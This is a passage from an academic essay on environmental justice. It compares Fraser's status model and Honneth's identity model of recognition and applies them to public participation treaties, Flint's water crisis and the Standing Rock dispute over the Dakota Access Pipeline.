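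The Escazú Agreement guarantees the same three kinds of right in Latin America and the Caribbean. Governments adopted it in Costa Rica in 2018, and it came into force in April 2021. It also requires states to help people take part when they mainly speak a language other than the official one, and to protect environmental defenders, who risk being murdered in parts of the region. By April 2026, 24 of the 33 eligible countries had signed it and 19 were parties, according to CEPAL's *COP 4 of the Escazú Agreement Approves Key Decisions* (2026). Dialogue Earth's *The Escazú Agreement is a powerful promise yet to be fulfilled* lists Brazil, Peru, Guatemala and Costa Rica itself among the countries outside it. On 17 November 2026, a Brazilian Senate committee approved hearings on the treaty's possible effects but did not set a date for them (Senado Federal, *Indústria e acordo ambiental serão temas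 de audiências na CRE*, 2026). The United States belongs to neither treaty.

Some governments have also limited their commitments under the convention. Switzerland entered a reservation restricting environmental organisations' right of appeal on nuclear matters, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties. Finland declared that it need not allow appeals against a government's decision in principle if people can appeal later. By then, a project may be hard to stop. Belarus left the convention in October 2022.

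Members of the public can complain to the Aarhus compliance committee, but it can't force a state to act. In November 2025 the British government refused to endorse the committee's findings that Britain does not routinely consult the public on draft environmental laws and that going to court costs too much. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, warns that more than half the parties to Aarhus have yet to pay their 2026 contributions. Escazú commits states to protecting environmental defenders, but Latinoamérica21 reports that only 26 per cent of recorded cases involving defenders in the region have any form of state protection.

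### When the decision has already been made

Critics of participation say that a government may follow every one of these rules and still be using the public to legitimise something it has already decided. Denk makes this charge against the German search. The law aims at broad social consensus, but it also commits Germany to building a deep repository on its own territory, and nothing the participants say can stop that. He argues that even people who come to object lend the process their authority.

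He also reports that well under 1 per cent of Germany's population has taken part. About 400 people registered as ordinary citizens for the first of a series of conferences in 2021. That number fell to about 300 and then 200, and only 25 took part in the forum that followed in 2022. Those who attend are generally better off.

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation, ranked forms of participation on a ladder of eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are meant to educate or "cure" the public, so she didn't count them as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. She called these tokenism, because people may speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens real power. By her standard, most of what Aarhus and Escazú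 guarantee is tokenism, although the right to go to court gives people some leverage.

The geographer Laura Pulido went further, arguing in 2017 that the American environmental justice movement had relied too much on the state, which she saw as deeply invested in the racial and economic order that produces the pollution. She wanted activists to treat the state as an adversary. If she is right, better hearings will achieve little, because the agencies that run them are not neutral. Her view gained some support in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Clinton's 1994 order on environmental justice, the movement's best-known federal victory.

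A process can be honest while taking some things as settled, which answers part of Denk's objection. The nuclear waste exists, an elected parliament decided to bury it, and the location and design still matter enormously. The process would be a sham if officials had already picked the site and were pretending otherwise. Denk's stronger complaint is that the process separates the waste from the industry that makes it. Germany's nuclear phase-out did not cover the uranium enrichment plant at Gronau, so whether to keep supporting that industry is still an open question, and the participants have no say in it.

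His figures are less damaging than they look, because low attendance does not show that people were excluded. One per cent of Germany's population would be about 830,000 people, too many to hold a discussion. The early meetings also took place when 54 per cent of the country was still under consideration, so most people had no particular reason to think the repository would come to them. The absence of poorer people is more worrying, and so is the fall from 400 to 25, because those people had wanted to take part. Choosing participants at random would help with both problems. When the Swiss canton of Aargau needed a landfill, randomly selected citizens eliminated possible sites step by step, with help from experts, and agreed on one.

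Pulido's argument is a good reason for campaigners not to put all their effort into hearings, but it is hard to accept as a reason to give up on official procedures. The opponents at Wellenberg beat the canton's own government with votes and a veto that they had won through the canton's institutions. A movement that ignored the state would still need somebody with the power to stop a company from building.

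More control for residents is not always fairer, though Arnstein's ladder suggests it is. Full control for Wolfenschiessen would have meant a repository that most voters in the canton did not want. Arnstein granted that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, but her ladder doesn't specify which citizens should be in control.

Campaigners must still decide whether to attend. The anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt rejected the process during the consultation that preceded the German law. *Green politics or environmental blues* (Mitchell, 2006) cites Young herself (2001) for the objection that deliberative democracy fails to accommodate activists' concerns. An activist may reasonably refuse to discuss the details of a plan she thinks nobody should be considering. Officials can't remove that dilemma, but they can say at the start what is still undecided, and they can stop treating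 attendance as agreement.

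## Disrespect for standing in the status and identity models of recognition

The identity model defines misrecognition as an injury to people's sense of who they are. Nancy Fraser's status model defines it as a social arrangement that stops people from dealing with others as equals, whether or not it hurts their feelings. The two models require different evidence and sometimes different remedies. For example, a county could translate every notice, hold the hearing in the town itself and publish a reply to every objection, while its officials still looked down on the residents as people who live near landfills. The residents would have little to complain about in the procedure, but whether they had a complaint about recognition would depend on which definition was used.

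### How contempt can injure

The identity model goes back to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who argued in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that nobody becomes a self-conscious person alone. In Hegel's story of the master and the slave, two people each want the other to acknowledge them, and they fight until one submits. The master gets obedience, but the slave's acknowledgement doesn't satisfy him because he doesn't respect the slave's judgement. *Rethinking Recognition* (Fraser 2000) explains that Hegel's ideal is a relation in which each person sees the other both as an equal and as separate.

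The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor used this idea in *The Politics of Recognition* to explain why so many modern political movements demand recognition. He begins with the decline of aristocratic honour, which depended on inequality, just as the Order of Canada would be worthless if the government gave it to every adult Canadian. Democracies replaced honour with dignity, which everyone shares. From the late eighteenth century, writers such as Johann Gottfried Herder added that each person, and each people, has an original way of being human and ought to be true to it. Others automatically recognised a nobleman's rank, but they may not recognise an identity that someone has to discover for herself.

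A failure of recognition matters, in Taylor's view, because people work out who they are in conversation with others. They keep arguing with their parents in their heads long after their parents have died. If society keeps showing a group's members a contemptible picture of themselves, some of them will come to believe it. Taylor cites the feminist argument that women who have come to believe they are inferior may be unable to take opportunities even after the obstacles are gone. He therefore calls recognition "a vital human need" and not just a courtesy.

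Taylor distinguishes two demands based on equal respect. One is that everyone have the same rights. The other is that what makes a person or group distinctive be acknowledged, which may require different rights, such as giving aboriginal bands powers of self-government that other Canadians lack. People who make the second demand often suspect that supposedly neutral rules are the majority's customs.

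### Love, law and esteem

The German philosopher Axel Honneth made the identity model more systematic. He found that neither Hegel nor the American social psychologist George Herbert Mead had properly examined disrespect, so he classified its forms by the part of a person's relation to herself that each one damages (Honneth 1995). The American philosopher Christopher Zurn sets out the scheme in *Recognition, Redistribution, and Democracy*.

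Love and friendship support what Honneth calls self-confidence, a trust in one's own body and in the stability of the surrounding world that is more basic than confidence in one's talents. A child learns this trust from parents who reliably attend to her, and torture and rape can destroy it.

The state supports a person's self-respect when it gives her the same legal rights as every other citizen, because it thereby acknowledges her as an adult who can make her own decisions and answer for them. It disrespects her in this way if it withholds rights that it gives to others.

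People receive esteem when their community values what they in particular contribute to it, and this supports their self-esteem. They lose that esteem when others treat their whole way of life as worthless. Honneth distinguishes esteem from legal recognition because legal recognition must be based on what all citizens have in common, whereas we esteem people for what is particular to them.

In Kettleman City, the county gave English speakers information that it did not give to people who read only Spanish. This looks like the legal kind of disrespect. Maricela Mares-Alatorre's question about why her area was fit for everybody else's trash is closer to a complaint about esteem.

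On this view, misrecognition injures people much as malnutrition does, by depriving them of something they need to develop and run their own lives. In *Integrity and Disrespect*, Honneth (1992) describes recognition as something people need to safeguard their integrity. The theory also explains protest. A person who feels humiliated may blame herself, but learning that others in her group have had the same experience gives her a reason to organise with them.

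### From identity to standing

Fraser accepts that contempt can do this kind of damage but denies that the damage is what makes misrecognition unjust. On her status model, misrecognition occurs when institutionalised patterns of cultural value prevent some people from taking part in social life as peers. A pattern of cultural value is a shared ranking of kinds of people, in which some count as normal and others count as deficient or are left out. Institutions can build such a ranking into law, government policy or professional practice, and people can enforce it through long-standing custom. Private contempt alone doesn't count as misrecognition, nor does a ranking that leaves everyone able to take part as peers. Fraser's examples include police who treat black people as likely criminals and welfare policies that treat single mothers as irresponsible scroungers.

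In *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics*, Fraser (1996) says that justice requires participatory parity, meaning social arrangements that let all adult members of society interact as peers. Equal legal rights are necessary for this, as are at least two other conditions. People must have enough resources to be independent and have a voice, and institutionalised patterns of value must express equal respect for everyone and give everyone an equal chance of winning esteem.

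Either condition can fail without the other. A black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi to stop for him needs recognition, even though he has plenty of money. A skilled white man who loses his factory job after a speculative merger needs redistribution, though nobody has looked down on him. Fraser left room for a third, political condition, which concerns rules that shut people out of decisions. She added it to the theory in 2005, according to *Nancy Fraser and the Theory of Participatory Parity* (Ferrarese, 2015). Parity still applied to families, workplaces and clubs as well as to politics after that addition.

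Fraser names three forms of misrecognition. Cultural domination means having to live by another culture's ways of interpreting and communicating, as when a court accepts only written title deeds from people who pass on their land by word of mouth. Non-recognition means being invisible in a society's authoritative practices, and COICA's complaint about environmentalists who pictured the Amazon as empty is a good example. Disrespect, in Fraser's narrow sense, means routine disparagement in public stereotypes or everyday life.

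Fraser had already used this list in 1995, and Zurn (2003) observes in *Identity or Status?* that her wording then left it unclear how firmly institutions had to support a stereotype before it counted. Her later answer is stricter, and Zurn suggests that under it Italian-Americans perhaps no longer suffer misrecognition, because the demeaning stereotypes they still face no longer keep them from taking part as equals.

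Fraser's main example is a marriage law that excludes same-sex couples. The law treats heterosexuality as normal and homosexuality as perverse, and it denies gay couples the standing and entitlements that straight couples have. One remedy is to legalise same-sex marriage. Another is to stop privileging marriage and distribute benefits like health insurance on some other basis, such as citizenship. She thinks either would, in principle, restore parity.

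Someone who held the identity model would probably prefer legalising same-sex marriage, because separating health insurance from marriage does nothing to affirm gay relationships. Even on Fraser's own terms, that separation works only if the state also stops treating marriage as an honour. A title reserved for straight couples would still rank them above gay couples if it carried no benefits.

Fraser gives several reasons for not defining misrecognition as psychological harm. People disagree about what makes a life good, so a claim that rests on one account of self-realisation can't bind those who hold another. Psychological theories may also turn out to be false, whereas a marriage law that excludes gay couples would be unjust even if every gay person had excellent self-esteem. Theorists who locate the harm in the victim's mind can easily end up blaming the victim, and if they locate it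 in the oppressor's mind, the remedy seems to be policing beliefs. Ferrarese recounts Fraser's example of American shelters for battered women, where professional staff increasingly treated the women as clients with complicated psyches and seldom as potential activists. Fraser also argues that Honneth's theory implies a right to social esteem, which is absurd because esteem owed to everyone would be as meaningless as an Order of Canada awarded to everyone.

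Honneth answers the point about disagreement by saying that he intends his three relations to self as conditions for any good life, whatever a person's aims. Zurn thinks this fails, because the theory still assumes that people should seek individual fulfilment in this world, and some religions teach otherwise. Zurn also doubts that Fraser can stay neutral. People who argue about whether single-sex schools demean girls soon start arguing about what sort of life is worth leading.

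### Does identity politics crowd out money and freeze groups?

Fraser makes two further charges against the identity model. She calls them displacement and reification.

Displacement means that arguments about recognition replace arguments about wealth. Some people who hold the identity model ignore economics. For example, they attack demeaning images of women without asking how contempt for "feminine" work lowers women's wages. Others notice economic injustice but think cultural contempt causes it, so that raising esteem for a group would eventually raise its income. Fraser replies that markets work partly independently of cultural esteem. A man who lost his factory job because the plant closed after a merger would have lost it however much people respected factory workers.

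Honneth replies that his theory does cover distribution, because he takes economic conflicts to be struggles over recognition too. He thinks that how much a society pays for a kind of work depends on how much it esteems the people who do it. This is part of his larger claim that all injustice is misrecognition. Fraser and Honneth argued at length about whether recognition covers distribution in *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003), without settling it. Smith, in *Recognition, Culture and Economy*, calls it tendentious of Fraser to accuse Honneth of reducing everything to culture, since in the 1980s Honneth had already described social conflict as a struggle between groups over an unequal division of burdens and privileges.

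Zurn agrees with Fraser about the economy, including that Honneth can't explain the closed factory, but disagrees with her about the identity model. He argues that someone can hold both that misrecognition injures people's identities and that poverty is a separate injustice with separate causes. This seems right. Taylor says almost nothing about economic inequality in his essay and can fairly be criticized for that, but a theory of misrecognition can leave room for other injustices.

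Reification means treating a group's identity as fixed. When a movement demands respect for an authentic culture, its members come under pressure to conform to it. A woman who criticises the group's treatment of women looks disloyal, and nobody questions how the men who speak for the group gained that role. Fraser finds this ironic because the identity model began with the idea that people form their identities in dialogue, yet she thinks it leads to groups describing themselves and refusing to let outsiders question the description.

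Honneth replies, in a passage Zurn quotes, that his critics have mistaken one kind of recognition for the whole. People can demand freedom from violence, or the same rights as other citizens, without displaying a group identity. Zurn agrees, and argues that Fraser's real target is a romantic notion of authenticity that an identity theorist doesn't need.

Taylor is more open to the charge. He sympathises with French-speaking Canadians who want to guarantee that their culture survives indefinitely, which may restrict what its present members can do. Zurn quotes the philosopher Anthony Appiah's worry that a black or gay person who wins respect on these terms gets a new script to follow, and so may exchange "one kind of tyranny" for another. But Taylor expects cultures to change as they learn from one another, and Zurn reads him as saying that we owe other cultures only a presumption of worth,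 which closer study could overturn.

So reification is more a risk for movements than a defect in the identity model itself. Officials also run this risk, because they find it convenient to deal with one spokesman per community.

### Who can tell when misrecognition has happened

Proponents of the identity model usually start with what people say they have experienced. This is appealing because people treated with contempt often notice it before anyone else does. But they can also fail to notice disrespect, or perceive it where there is none.

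Some people who feel disrespected have no just complaint. A white supremacist may feel sincerely humiliated when colleagues shun him and no party will have him as a candidate. Fraser thinks it is not unjust to devalue his views, because they unjustly devalue other people and reject the idea of parity. Zurn points out that Honneth can also dismiss his complaint, since a theory of healthy development gives grounds for refusing to encourage this sort of self. But Honneth has to rely on that theory, because the man's report of his experience doesn't distinguish him from anyone else who feels humiliated.

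Other people have a just complaint but don't feel wronged. In Zurn's example, legal definitions of rape that draw on stereotypes of female sexuality may subordinate women even if most women see nothing wrong with them. Sometimes the victims lack words for what was done to them. Women could not easily complain of "sexual harassment" or "date rape" until feminists coined the terms. Ferrarese explains that Fraser therefore refuses to treat the absence of protest as evidence that nothing is wrong.

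The identity model can explain why some victims do not complain, because Taylor's account predicts that some will internalise contempt and stop objecting to it. But if contentment is treated as a sign of suffering too severe to notice, and complaints are also treated as signs of suffering, nothing people say could count against the theory. An identity theorist therefore needs an independent account of a healthy self, and people with different ideals disagree about what that is.

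Fraser asks claimants to show publicly that institutions deny them parity. Part of this is easy to check, because anyone can read a marriage statute, but it is harder to show that the disparity is unjust. Fraser thinks it is fair to keep creationists from shaping a science curriculum, because their beliefs would undermine its purpose, but unfair to give them worse health care. She has no formula for deciding such cases and is inclined to leave them to fair democratic deliberation.

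But deliberation is fair only if the participants can already take part as peers, so people would need participatory parity to find out whether they have it. Fraser admits this circularity in a footnote but denies that it is vicious. She distinguishes taking part in an existing practice from taking part in the critical evaluation of that practice. A gay couple whom the law bars from marrying may still be able to argue on equal terms about whether the law should change.

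Perhaps they can, but the same contempt that produced the law may also make legislators less inclined to listen to them. The political theorist Simon Thompson makes this objection in *On the Circularity of Democratic Justice*. Unfair deliberation can produce unjust decisions, which leave the losers poorer, less respected and less able to influence the next decision. Fraser relies on people's capacity to question their own rules. Thompson replies that those who already have power would need a motive to share it, information about whom they were excluding, and the means to put things right. Fraser also relies on what she calls counter-publics, in which subordinate groups work out their own arguments, but Thompson doubts that these groups can make anyone act on them.

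This is a little too gloomy, because the circle can be broken. Swiss men voted two to one against giving women the federal vote in 1959, then two to one in favour in 1971. Women kept campaigning between the two votes, even though being unable to vote was supposed to make them powerless. But they still got the vote more than half a century after German women did.

Thompson's own solution builds on Fraser's notion of "good enough deliberation", meaning deliberation fair enough to make the next round fairer. He would give special protection to the minimum conditions for it, for example by requiring a large majority to change them. These might include a minimum wage, a vote for everyone, and the absence of contempt serious enough to ruin people's life chances. Such protection would help a society keep these conditions once it had them, but it is less clear how a society that lacks them would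 establish them. Requiring a large majority can also protect an unfair arrangement just as well as a fair one.

Zurn objects on different grounds that Fraser achieves objectivity by leaving out the damage contempt does to people, so she never has to judge how bad it is. He thinks theories of recognition were supposed to explain how people can still suffer from contempt after institutions become formally equal. Fraser can answer part of this because she counts informal customs as institutions, so her account covers the banker whom taxis won't pick up, even though no law stops them. It offers less to someone who is hurt by contempt but not excluded from anything.

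### A town that calls itself the Dump

Suppose the region did build its incinerator in town A because that minimised the expected number of cancers, and then built two more and a landfill there for the same reason. Forty years later, everyone calls the town the Dump, including its residents. The regional plan lists it as an "established waste area", so new plants there get a short environmental review instead of the full one required in B or C. By custom, nobody from A sits on the planning board. When a company proposes another incinerator, no one in A objects, and residents say that waste has to go somewhere and that this is what the town is for.

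On the status model, this looks like misrecognition whether or not the residents mind. The short review and the custom about the board treat people in A as needing less protection and less of a say than their neighbours. The region might reply that the short review is merely technical, because engineers have already studied the area, but this would be more convincing if a new plant beside the old chemical works in C also got a short review.

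Honneth could also object to the short review without interviewing anybody, since it gives the people of A weaker legal protection than others get, so the two models are closer here than Fraser suggests. They differ over the town's acceptance of its reputation. To find an injury to self-esteem, an identity theorist has to know what that acceptance consists of. If teenagers from A lie about where they live, and adults laugh at the idea of someone from the Dump chairing the board, the residents have probably absorbed their neighbours' contempt. But they may instead take pride in doing a necessary job well, in which case it would be insulting for an outsider to insist that they were damaged.

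Now suppose the region abolishes the special category and offers A a seat on the board, but the jokes continue. If employers in C throw away applications with an address in A, Fraser can still object, because custom is keeping people out of work. If the jokes harm only the residents' self-esteem, Honneth can object but Fraser cannot.

Then suppose the new seat stays empty because nobody in A sees themselves as the kind of person who sits on boards. Fraser could say that the residents are free to take part and have chosen not to, but her standard would then count them as equals on a board where they still have no voice. Or she could say that their shame is an obstacle to parity, which seems more plausible after forty years of rules and jokes, but to show that she would need some of the psychology she hoped to do without. It makes sense to use parity as the test of injustice and the identity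 model to explain why an unjust arrangement can outlast the rules that created it. Thompson has a similar hunch in *Participatory parity and self-realisation*, that Fraser's and Honneth's theories would work better as one, and the philosopher Nynke van Uffelen has since combined them in a definition for energy policy.

The two models also call for different remedies. An identity theorist would want the people of A to replace the self-image they got from their neighbours, perhaps through a museum about the plant workers or a campaign to retire the nickname. That might eventually fill the empty seat, but it could leave the short review in place. It could also reify the town's identity. If A becomes known as the proud home of the region's waste workers, a resident who wants the incinerators shut will look like a traitor.

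Fraser would start by changing the rules and, as with marriage, there is more than one way to do that. The region could give A the same full review as everyone else, or it could stop considering a town's history and choose by lot among the sites that meet its safety limit. Either change could work without anyone celebrating A's identity, but neither would remove the smoke from the existing plants. Fraser would treat that smoke mainly as a distributive matter. *From Redistribution to Recognition?* lists exposure to environmental toxicity among material inequalities, along with unequal income and health care.

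Settling all this by public deliberation within the region would be circular again, because B and C can easily outvote A, they benefit from sending their waste there, and the residents of A aren't complaining. An outside authority might intervene, as Judge Gunther did when he used a state law to overturn Kings County's approval. A judge can order a full review without waiting for B and C to change their minds. But judges only hear cases that someone brings, so somebody would first have to believe that the Dump deserved better.

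## Recognition claims in environmental conflicts

The Standing Rock Sioux have fought for ten years against the Dakota Access Pipeline, which carries crude oil under the lake they drink from. They object to the risk of a spill, but they also say that the United States government has treated their way of life as unimportant, ignored their authority over the land, and dismissed what they know about it.

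All three complaints are about recognition, but a government can address one without addressing the others. It might fund a museum of a people's culture but refuse to negotiate with their leaders, or sign agreements with the leaders but ignore their fishermen's reports of dead fish. The U'wa were defending a way of life when they called oil drilling an attack on their culture. COICA's demand to be treated as an equal partner was more about authority.

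### When officials don't believe residents

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defined testimonial injustice as giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. One of her examples is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which won't believe a black man's account over a white woman's.

The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, is often described in these terms. In April 2014 the city's state-appointed manager began taking its drinking water from the Flint River to save money. Residents complained that the water was brown, smelled bad and gave them rashes, and some brought bottles of it to public meetings. Officials told them it was safe. Early in 2015, tests at the home of resident LeeAnne Walters found lead at up to 397 parts per billion, compared with a federal action level of 15. Officials blamed her plumbing,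 although her pipes were plastic. That July a spokesman for the state's environment department said that anyone worried about lead could "relax". Residents then collected samples across the city with engineers from Virginia Tech, and a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, found that the share of young children with high blood lead levels had roughly doubled. The state disputed her figures before accepting them that autumn. In 2016 a task force appointed by the governor called the crisis a case of environmental injustice.

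It is less clear whether the Flint case fits Fricker's definition. Most people in Flint are black and many are poor, so prejudice is a plausible explanation. But Walters is white, and officials were just as dismissive of Hanna-Attisha and of a water expert at the U.S. EPA. They may have been protecting a decision they had already made, and might have disbelieved anyone who questioned it. To apply Fraser's status model, we don't need to know the officials' motives, only whether the city's institutions gave residents' evidence a fair chance to count.

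Taking testimony seriously requires checking it, but it doesn't require believing it. The officials would therefore have been wrong to dismiss the residents even if the water had turned out to be clean. The Kettleman City residents who suspected that the landfill was making people ill were also owed a proper investigation, whatever it found.

### A pipeline under Lake Oahe

Lake Oahe is a reservoir on the Missouri River in the Dakotas. In June 2014 Dakota Access, a subsidiary of Energy Transfer, told the Army Corps of Engineers that it wanted to lay a pipeline under the lake, 0.55 miles upstream of the Standing Rock reservation. The company had earlier considered a crossing about 10 miles north of Bismarck, North Dakota's mostly white capital. *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2017), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, explains why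 the company dropped that route. The Bismarck route would have been 11 miles longer, cost nearly $33 million more, passed close to protected sources of well water, and made it hard to comply with a state rule that keeps pipelines 500 feet from homes.

The Corps and the tribe still disagree about the consultation that followed. Between 2014 and 2016, the Corps wrote letters and offered meetings and site visits. The tribe often declined, or insisted that the Corps review the whole pipeline, not just the crossing. On 9 September 2016, in *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided that the Corps had probably met its duty to consult about historic sites, and he refused to halt construction.

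By then thousands of people were gathering in camps near the river. The government paused work at the lake the same day, and in December the Army said it would not grant an easement, the right to cross federal land, without looking more closely at other routes and at the tribe's treaty rights. President Trump took office in January 2017 and told the Corps to hurry. The Corps granted the easement on 8 February, and oil began to flow in June.

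Two weeks later Boasberg ruled that the Corps had not properly considered the effects of a spill on the tribe's fishing and hunting, or on environmental justice. In 2020 he ordered a full environmental review, cancelled the easement and told the company to shut the pipeline down. An appeal court upheld the review but reversed the shutdown, so the pipeline ran for almost six years without an easement.

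The Corps granted a new easement on 21 May 2026. Its conditions include better leak detection and an alternative water supply if oil gets into the lake (Steurer 2026, *Army Corps grants final approval for Dakota Access Pipeline*). The easement lasts 25 years, and this year's approvals raised the pipeline's capacity from 570,000 to 1.1 million barrels a day (Mindock 2026, *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues to shut down Dakota*). The tribe sued again on 9 October.

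### What the tribe is objecting to

The distributive complaint is that the tribe bears the risk of a spill so that other people can sell and burn the oil. Campaigners often add, as the law professor Jim Grijalva does in Lakota Law's *DAPL and Environmental Justice*, that the company moved the danger from white people to Native Americans. The company's figures complicate this second claim. The two nearest municipal water intakes below the Bismarck crossing serve about 84,500 people. The first drinking-water intake below the Lake Oahe crossing belongs to a non-tribal district of 3,491 people. Standing Rock's own intake was 26 miles downstream and served a few thousand people, and the tribe was due to get a new one about 50 miles further on.

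But the same reasoning would justify putting the incinerator in town A. The federal government had already taken about 56,000 acres of the Standing Rock reservation to create Lake Oahe, and had moved four of the tribe's communities.

The procedural complaint concerns how the Corps decided. Dakota Access prepared the environmental assessment itself, as the rules allow, with the Corps involved. To look for unfair effects on minorities, the Corps drew a half-mile circle around the crossing. The reservation lay 80 yards outside it. The two census tracts the Corps studied were 98 per cent white, and it concluded that there was "no concern regarding environmental justice". The EPA had advised the Corps to look further downstream, and the Corps's own chief counsel later questioned the choice of area. Boasberg could not see how half a mile was reasonable for an oil pipeline, since oil floats downriver.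 The tribe also says that it received only redacted copies of the company's spill plans.

The recognition complaint takes all three forms. Boasberg noted that the assessment did not mention the tribe's distinct cultural practices, although many members hunt, fish and gather for food. In a court complaint, the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe (2024) explains that the Lakota and Dakota call water the "first medicine" and use it in their most important ceremonies. In an earlier motion, which Boasberg rejected in March 2017, the tribes argued that the mere presence of oil under the lake would desecrate it, an objection that a better estimate of the chance of a leak doesn't address.

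To support its claim to authority, the tribe cites the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1851, in which the United States recognised a large territory as Sioux country. The pipeline crosses part of that territory, and the tribe says that a second treaty, in 1868, left that land in Sioux ownership, with hunting and fishing rights. This helps explain its conduct in the consultation. A government that believes it has rights over a territory has little reason to accept an invitation to comment on one river crossing, though the tribe's refusals counted against it in court.

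The dispute about knowledge escalated in September 2016. Tim Mentz, the tribe's specialist in cultural sites, surveyed land near the route and reported finding graves. The tribe gave his findings to the court on 2 September. It alleges that the company's contractors moved their machines some 20 miles to that land the next day and dug up the sites. State archaeologists who inspected the strip later that month reported no human bones, but bulldozers had already graded the ground. When the Corps granted the new easement this year, the tribe accused it of "a pattern of minimizing and rejecting Tribal expertise".

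If engineers could prove that the pipeline would never leak, the distributive complaint would mostly disappear, but the complaints about desecration and the treaties would remain. If the Corps had studied the whole river, shared every document, paid for the tribe's experts and then approved the crossing by itself, the tribe would have had a fair hearing but would still deny that the decision was the Corps's alone to make.

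### Figueroa and Whyte

The philosopher Robert Figueroa would sort these complaints into two groups instead of three. In *Environmental Justice, Technoscience, and Transformation* (2010), he explains that environmental justice has two equally basic parts, distribution and recognition, and that participation is a bridge between them. Voting and public hearings are closer to distribution, while stronger forms of participation, in which people help decide what counts as knowledge, are closer to recognition.

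This fits the argument over consultation at Standing Rock, where the tribe wanted to take part as a government. It fits the half-mile circle less well, because the Corps could have corrected that mistake by drawing a bigger circle without changing its view of the Sioux. It therefore seems useful to keep a separate category for procedure.

Figueroa's other idea is environmental identity, the parts of a group's culture and way of life that are tied to its physical surroundings. Environmental heritage is that identity over time. He argues that a community can win fair shares and political recognition and still lose its heritage. In Minamata, Japan, the Chisso company poisoned the sea with mercury, and for decades officials and doctors dismissed what the victims knew. In the 1990s the prefecture began a reconciliation campaign with memorials and concerts, and the mayor apologised. The organisers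 invited victims to the memorial's coffee house but wouldn't let them work there because of their disabilities, which is an example of honouring people without treating them as peers.

In *The Dakota Access Pipeline, Environmental Injustice, and U.S. Colonialism* (2017), the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte thinks that most arguments about the pipeline miss the main point. Its defenders, he writes, talk about safety precautions and how often the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers tried to consult. Whyte sees the pipeline as part of a history of settler colonialism that goes back to broken treaty promises in the nineteenth century. An agency will never find that kind of injustice by studying one permit at a time.

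Whyte had already argued, in a 2011 article on Indian country, that a theory that included recognition would be best at judging whether governments deal fairly with tribes. But he also listed three difficulties: tribes' situations differ enormously, their members disagree about what is traditional, and tribal governments sometimes make decisions that environmentalists dislike. The pipeline is an example of the third. The Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation, also in North Dakota, earns much of its income from oil, a lot of which it ships through Dakota Access, and in 2021 its leaders warned that a shutdown would cost it heavily. Anyone who supports Standing Rock because tribes should govern themselves has to take that nation's view seriously too, although respect for tribal authority can't settle a dispute between two tribes.

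### Recognition on the state's terms

Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political theorist, doubts that indigenous peoples should seek recognition from the state at all. In *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014) he starts from Hegel's argument that the master needs the slave's acknowledgement, which gives the slave some hope of equality. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique, had objected that colonial masters want the slave's labour, not his acknowledgement. Coulthard adds that in Canada they mainly want land. The state therefore has no need to treat indigenous peoples as equals. It can offer them cultural rights and some self-government on its own terms, while keeping the land and the final say. He also fears that people who negotiate on these terms for long enough will start to see themselves as the state sees them.

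The history of the Sioux gives him some support. In 1980 the US Supreme Court held that the government owed them compensation for taking the Black Hills in 1877. The court recognised the wrong, but it also decided the remedy. The Sioux have refused the money, now more than $1 billion, because they want the land.

One reply is that the tribe isn't asking for a new status when it demands that the United States keep a treaty, because a treaty is an agreement between governments and so presupposes that the tribe already has authority. Someone who sues over an unpaid debt doesn't concede that the debtor may decide how much is owed. But in this case the United States' own courts decide what it owes the tribe. In 2017 Boasberg accepted that the United States has a general duty of trust towards tribes, but held that Standing Rock could not enforce it without pointing to a law or treaty that created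 a specific duty.

A more practical reply is that the tribe's lawsuits forced the Corps to spend years on a proper review and probably helped secure the conditions on the new easement. Coulthard accepts that indigenous peoples can't simply ignore the courts, but asks them to be more suspicious of the state. He could also point out that the oil has kept flowing since 2017 (Dura, 2026, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Files New Lawsuit to Shut Down Dakota Access*).

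Fraser's status model avoids part of this objection. If people need recognition from others, as Taylor and Honneth think, the powerful can withhold it. Fraser's model assesses institutions, so a state can fail its test even if it speaks warmly of indigenous culture.

But Coulthard also objects that Fraser assumes the settler state is the society in which indigenous people should be included. This seems right about her original standard, which compares adult members of one society. If every Standing Rock Sioux had the same income, influence and respect as other Americans, they would have participatory parity, but the rest of the country could still outvote them about the lake.

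Fraser's later work helps. She argues that a political boundary can itself be unjust when it is drawn so that some people can't press their claims, an injustice she calls misframing. A defender of her theory could say that the United States has misframed a dispute between nations as a dispute about a permit. This account describes the tribe's complaint well, but it requires parity between peoples as well as individuals. It is hard to say what parity between a small tribe and the United States would involve, since Standing Rock would have a veto if each nation had an equal vote but almost no influence if each person did.

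### Does the scheme carry Western assumptions?

Drawing on Latin American thinkers, Lina Álvarez and Brendan Coolsaet warn more broadly in *Decolonizing Environmental Justice Studies* (2020) that scholars who apply the three-part scheme around the world may export Western ideas with it. Scholars who discuss distribution tend to treat nature as a stock of goods and harms to share out, and those who discuss procedure and recognition tend to assume that a state will run the hearings and grant respect. Writing about pollution law in Indian country, Skinner-Thompson similarly argues in *Tribal Air* that distributive and procedural justice don't fully account for tribal sovereignty or the continuing effects of colonisation.

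The origin of an idea doesn't show whether it is sound, and Schlosberg took the idea of recognition partly from indigenous groups' own writing. But groups that want to influence an oil company or a judge have to put their claims in terms the company or judge will accept, so their public statements may leave out claims that can't be put that way.

Sovereignty fits under recognition once the standard covers peoples as well as persons, but the claim that oil desecrates the lake fits less well. Recognition covers officials' disrespect for people who hold the water sacred, but some Lakota may mean that the water itself has been wronged. A secular court can't easily rule on that, though it can reject an assessment that treats the lake only as a water supply.

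## Whether procedure and recognition reduce to fair distribution

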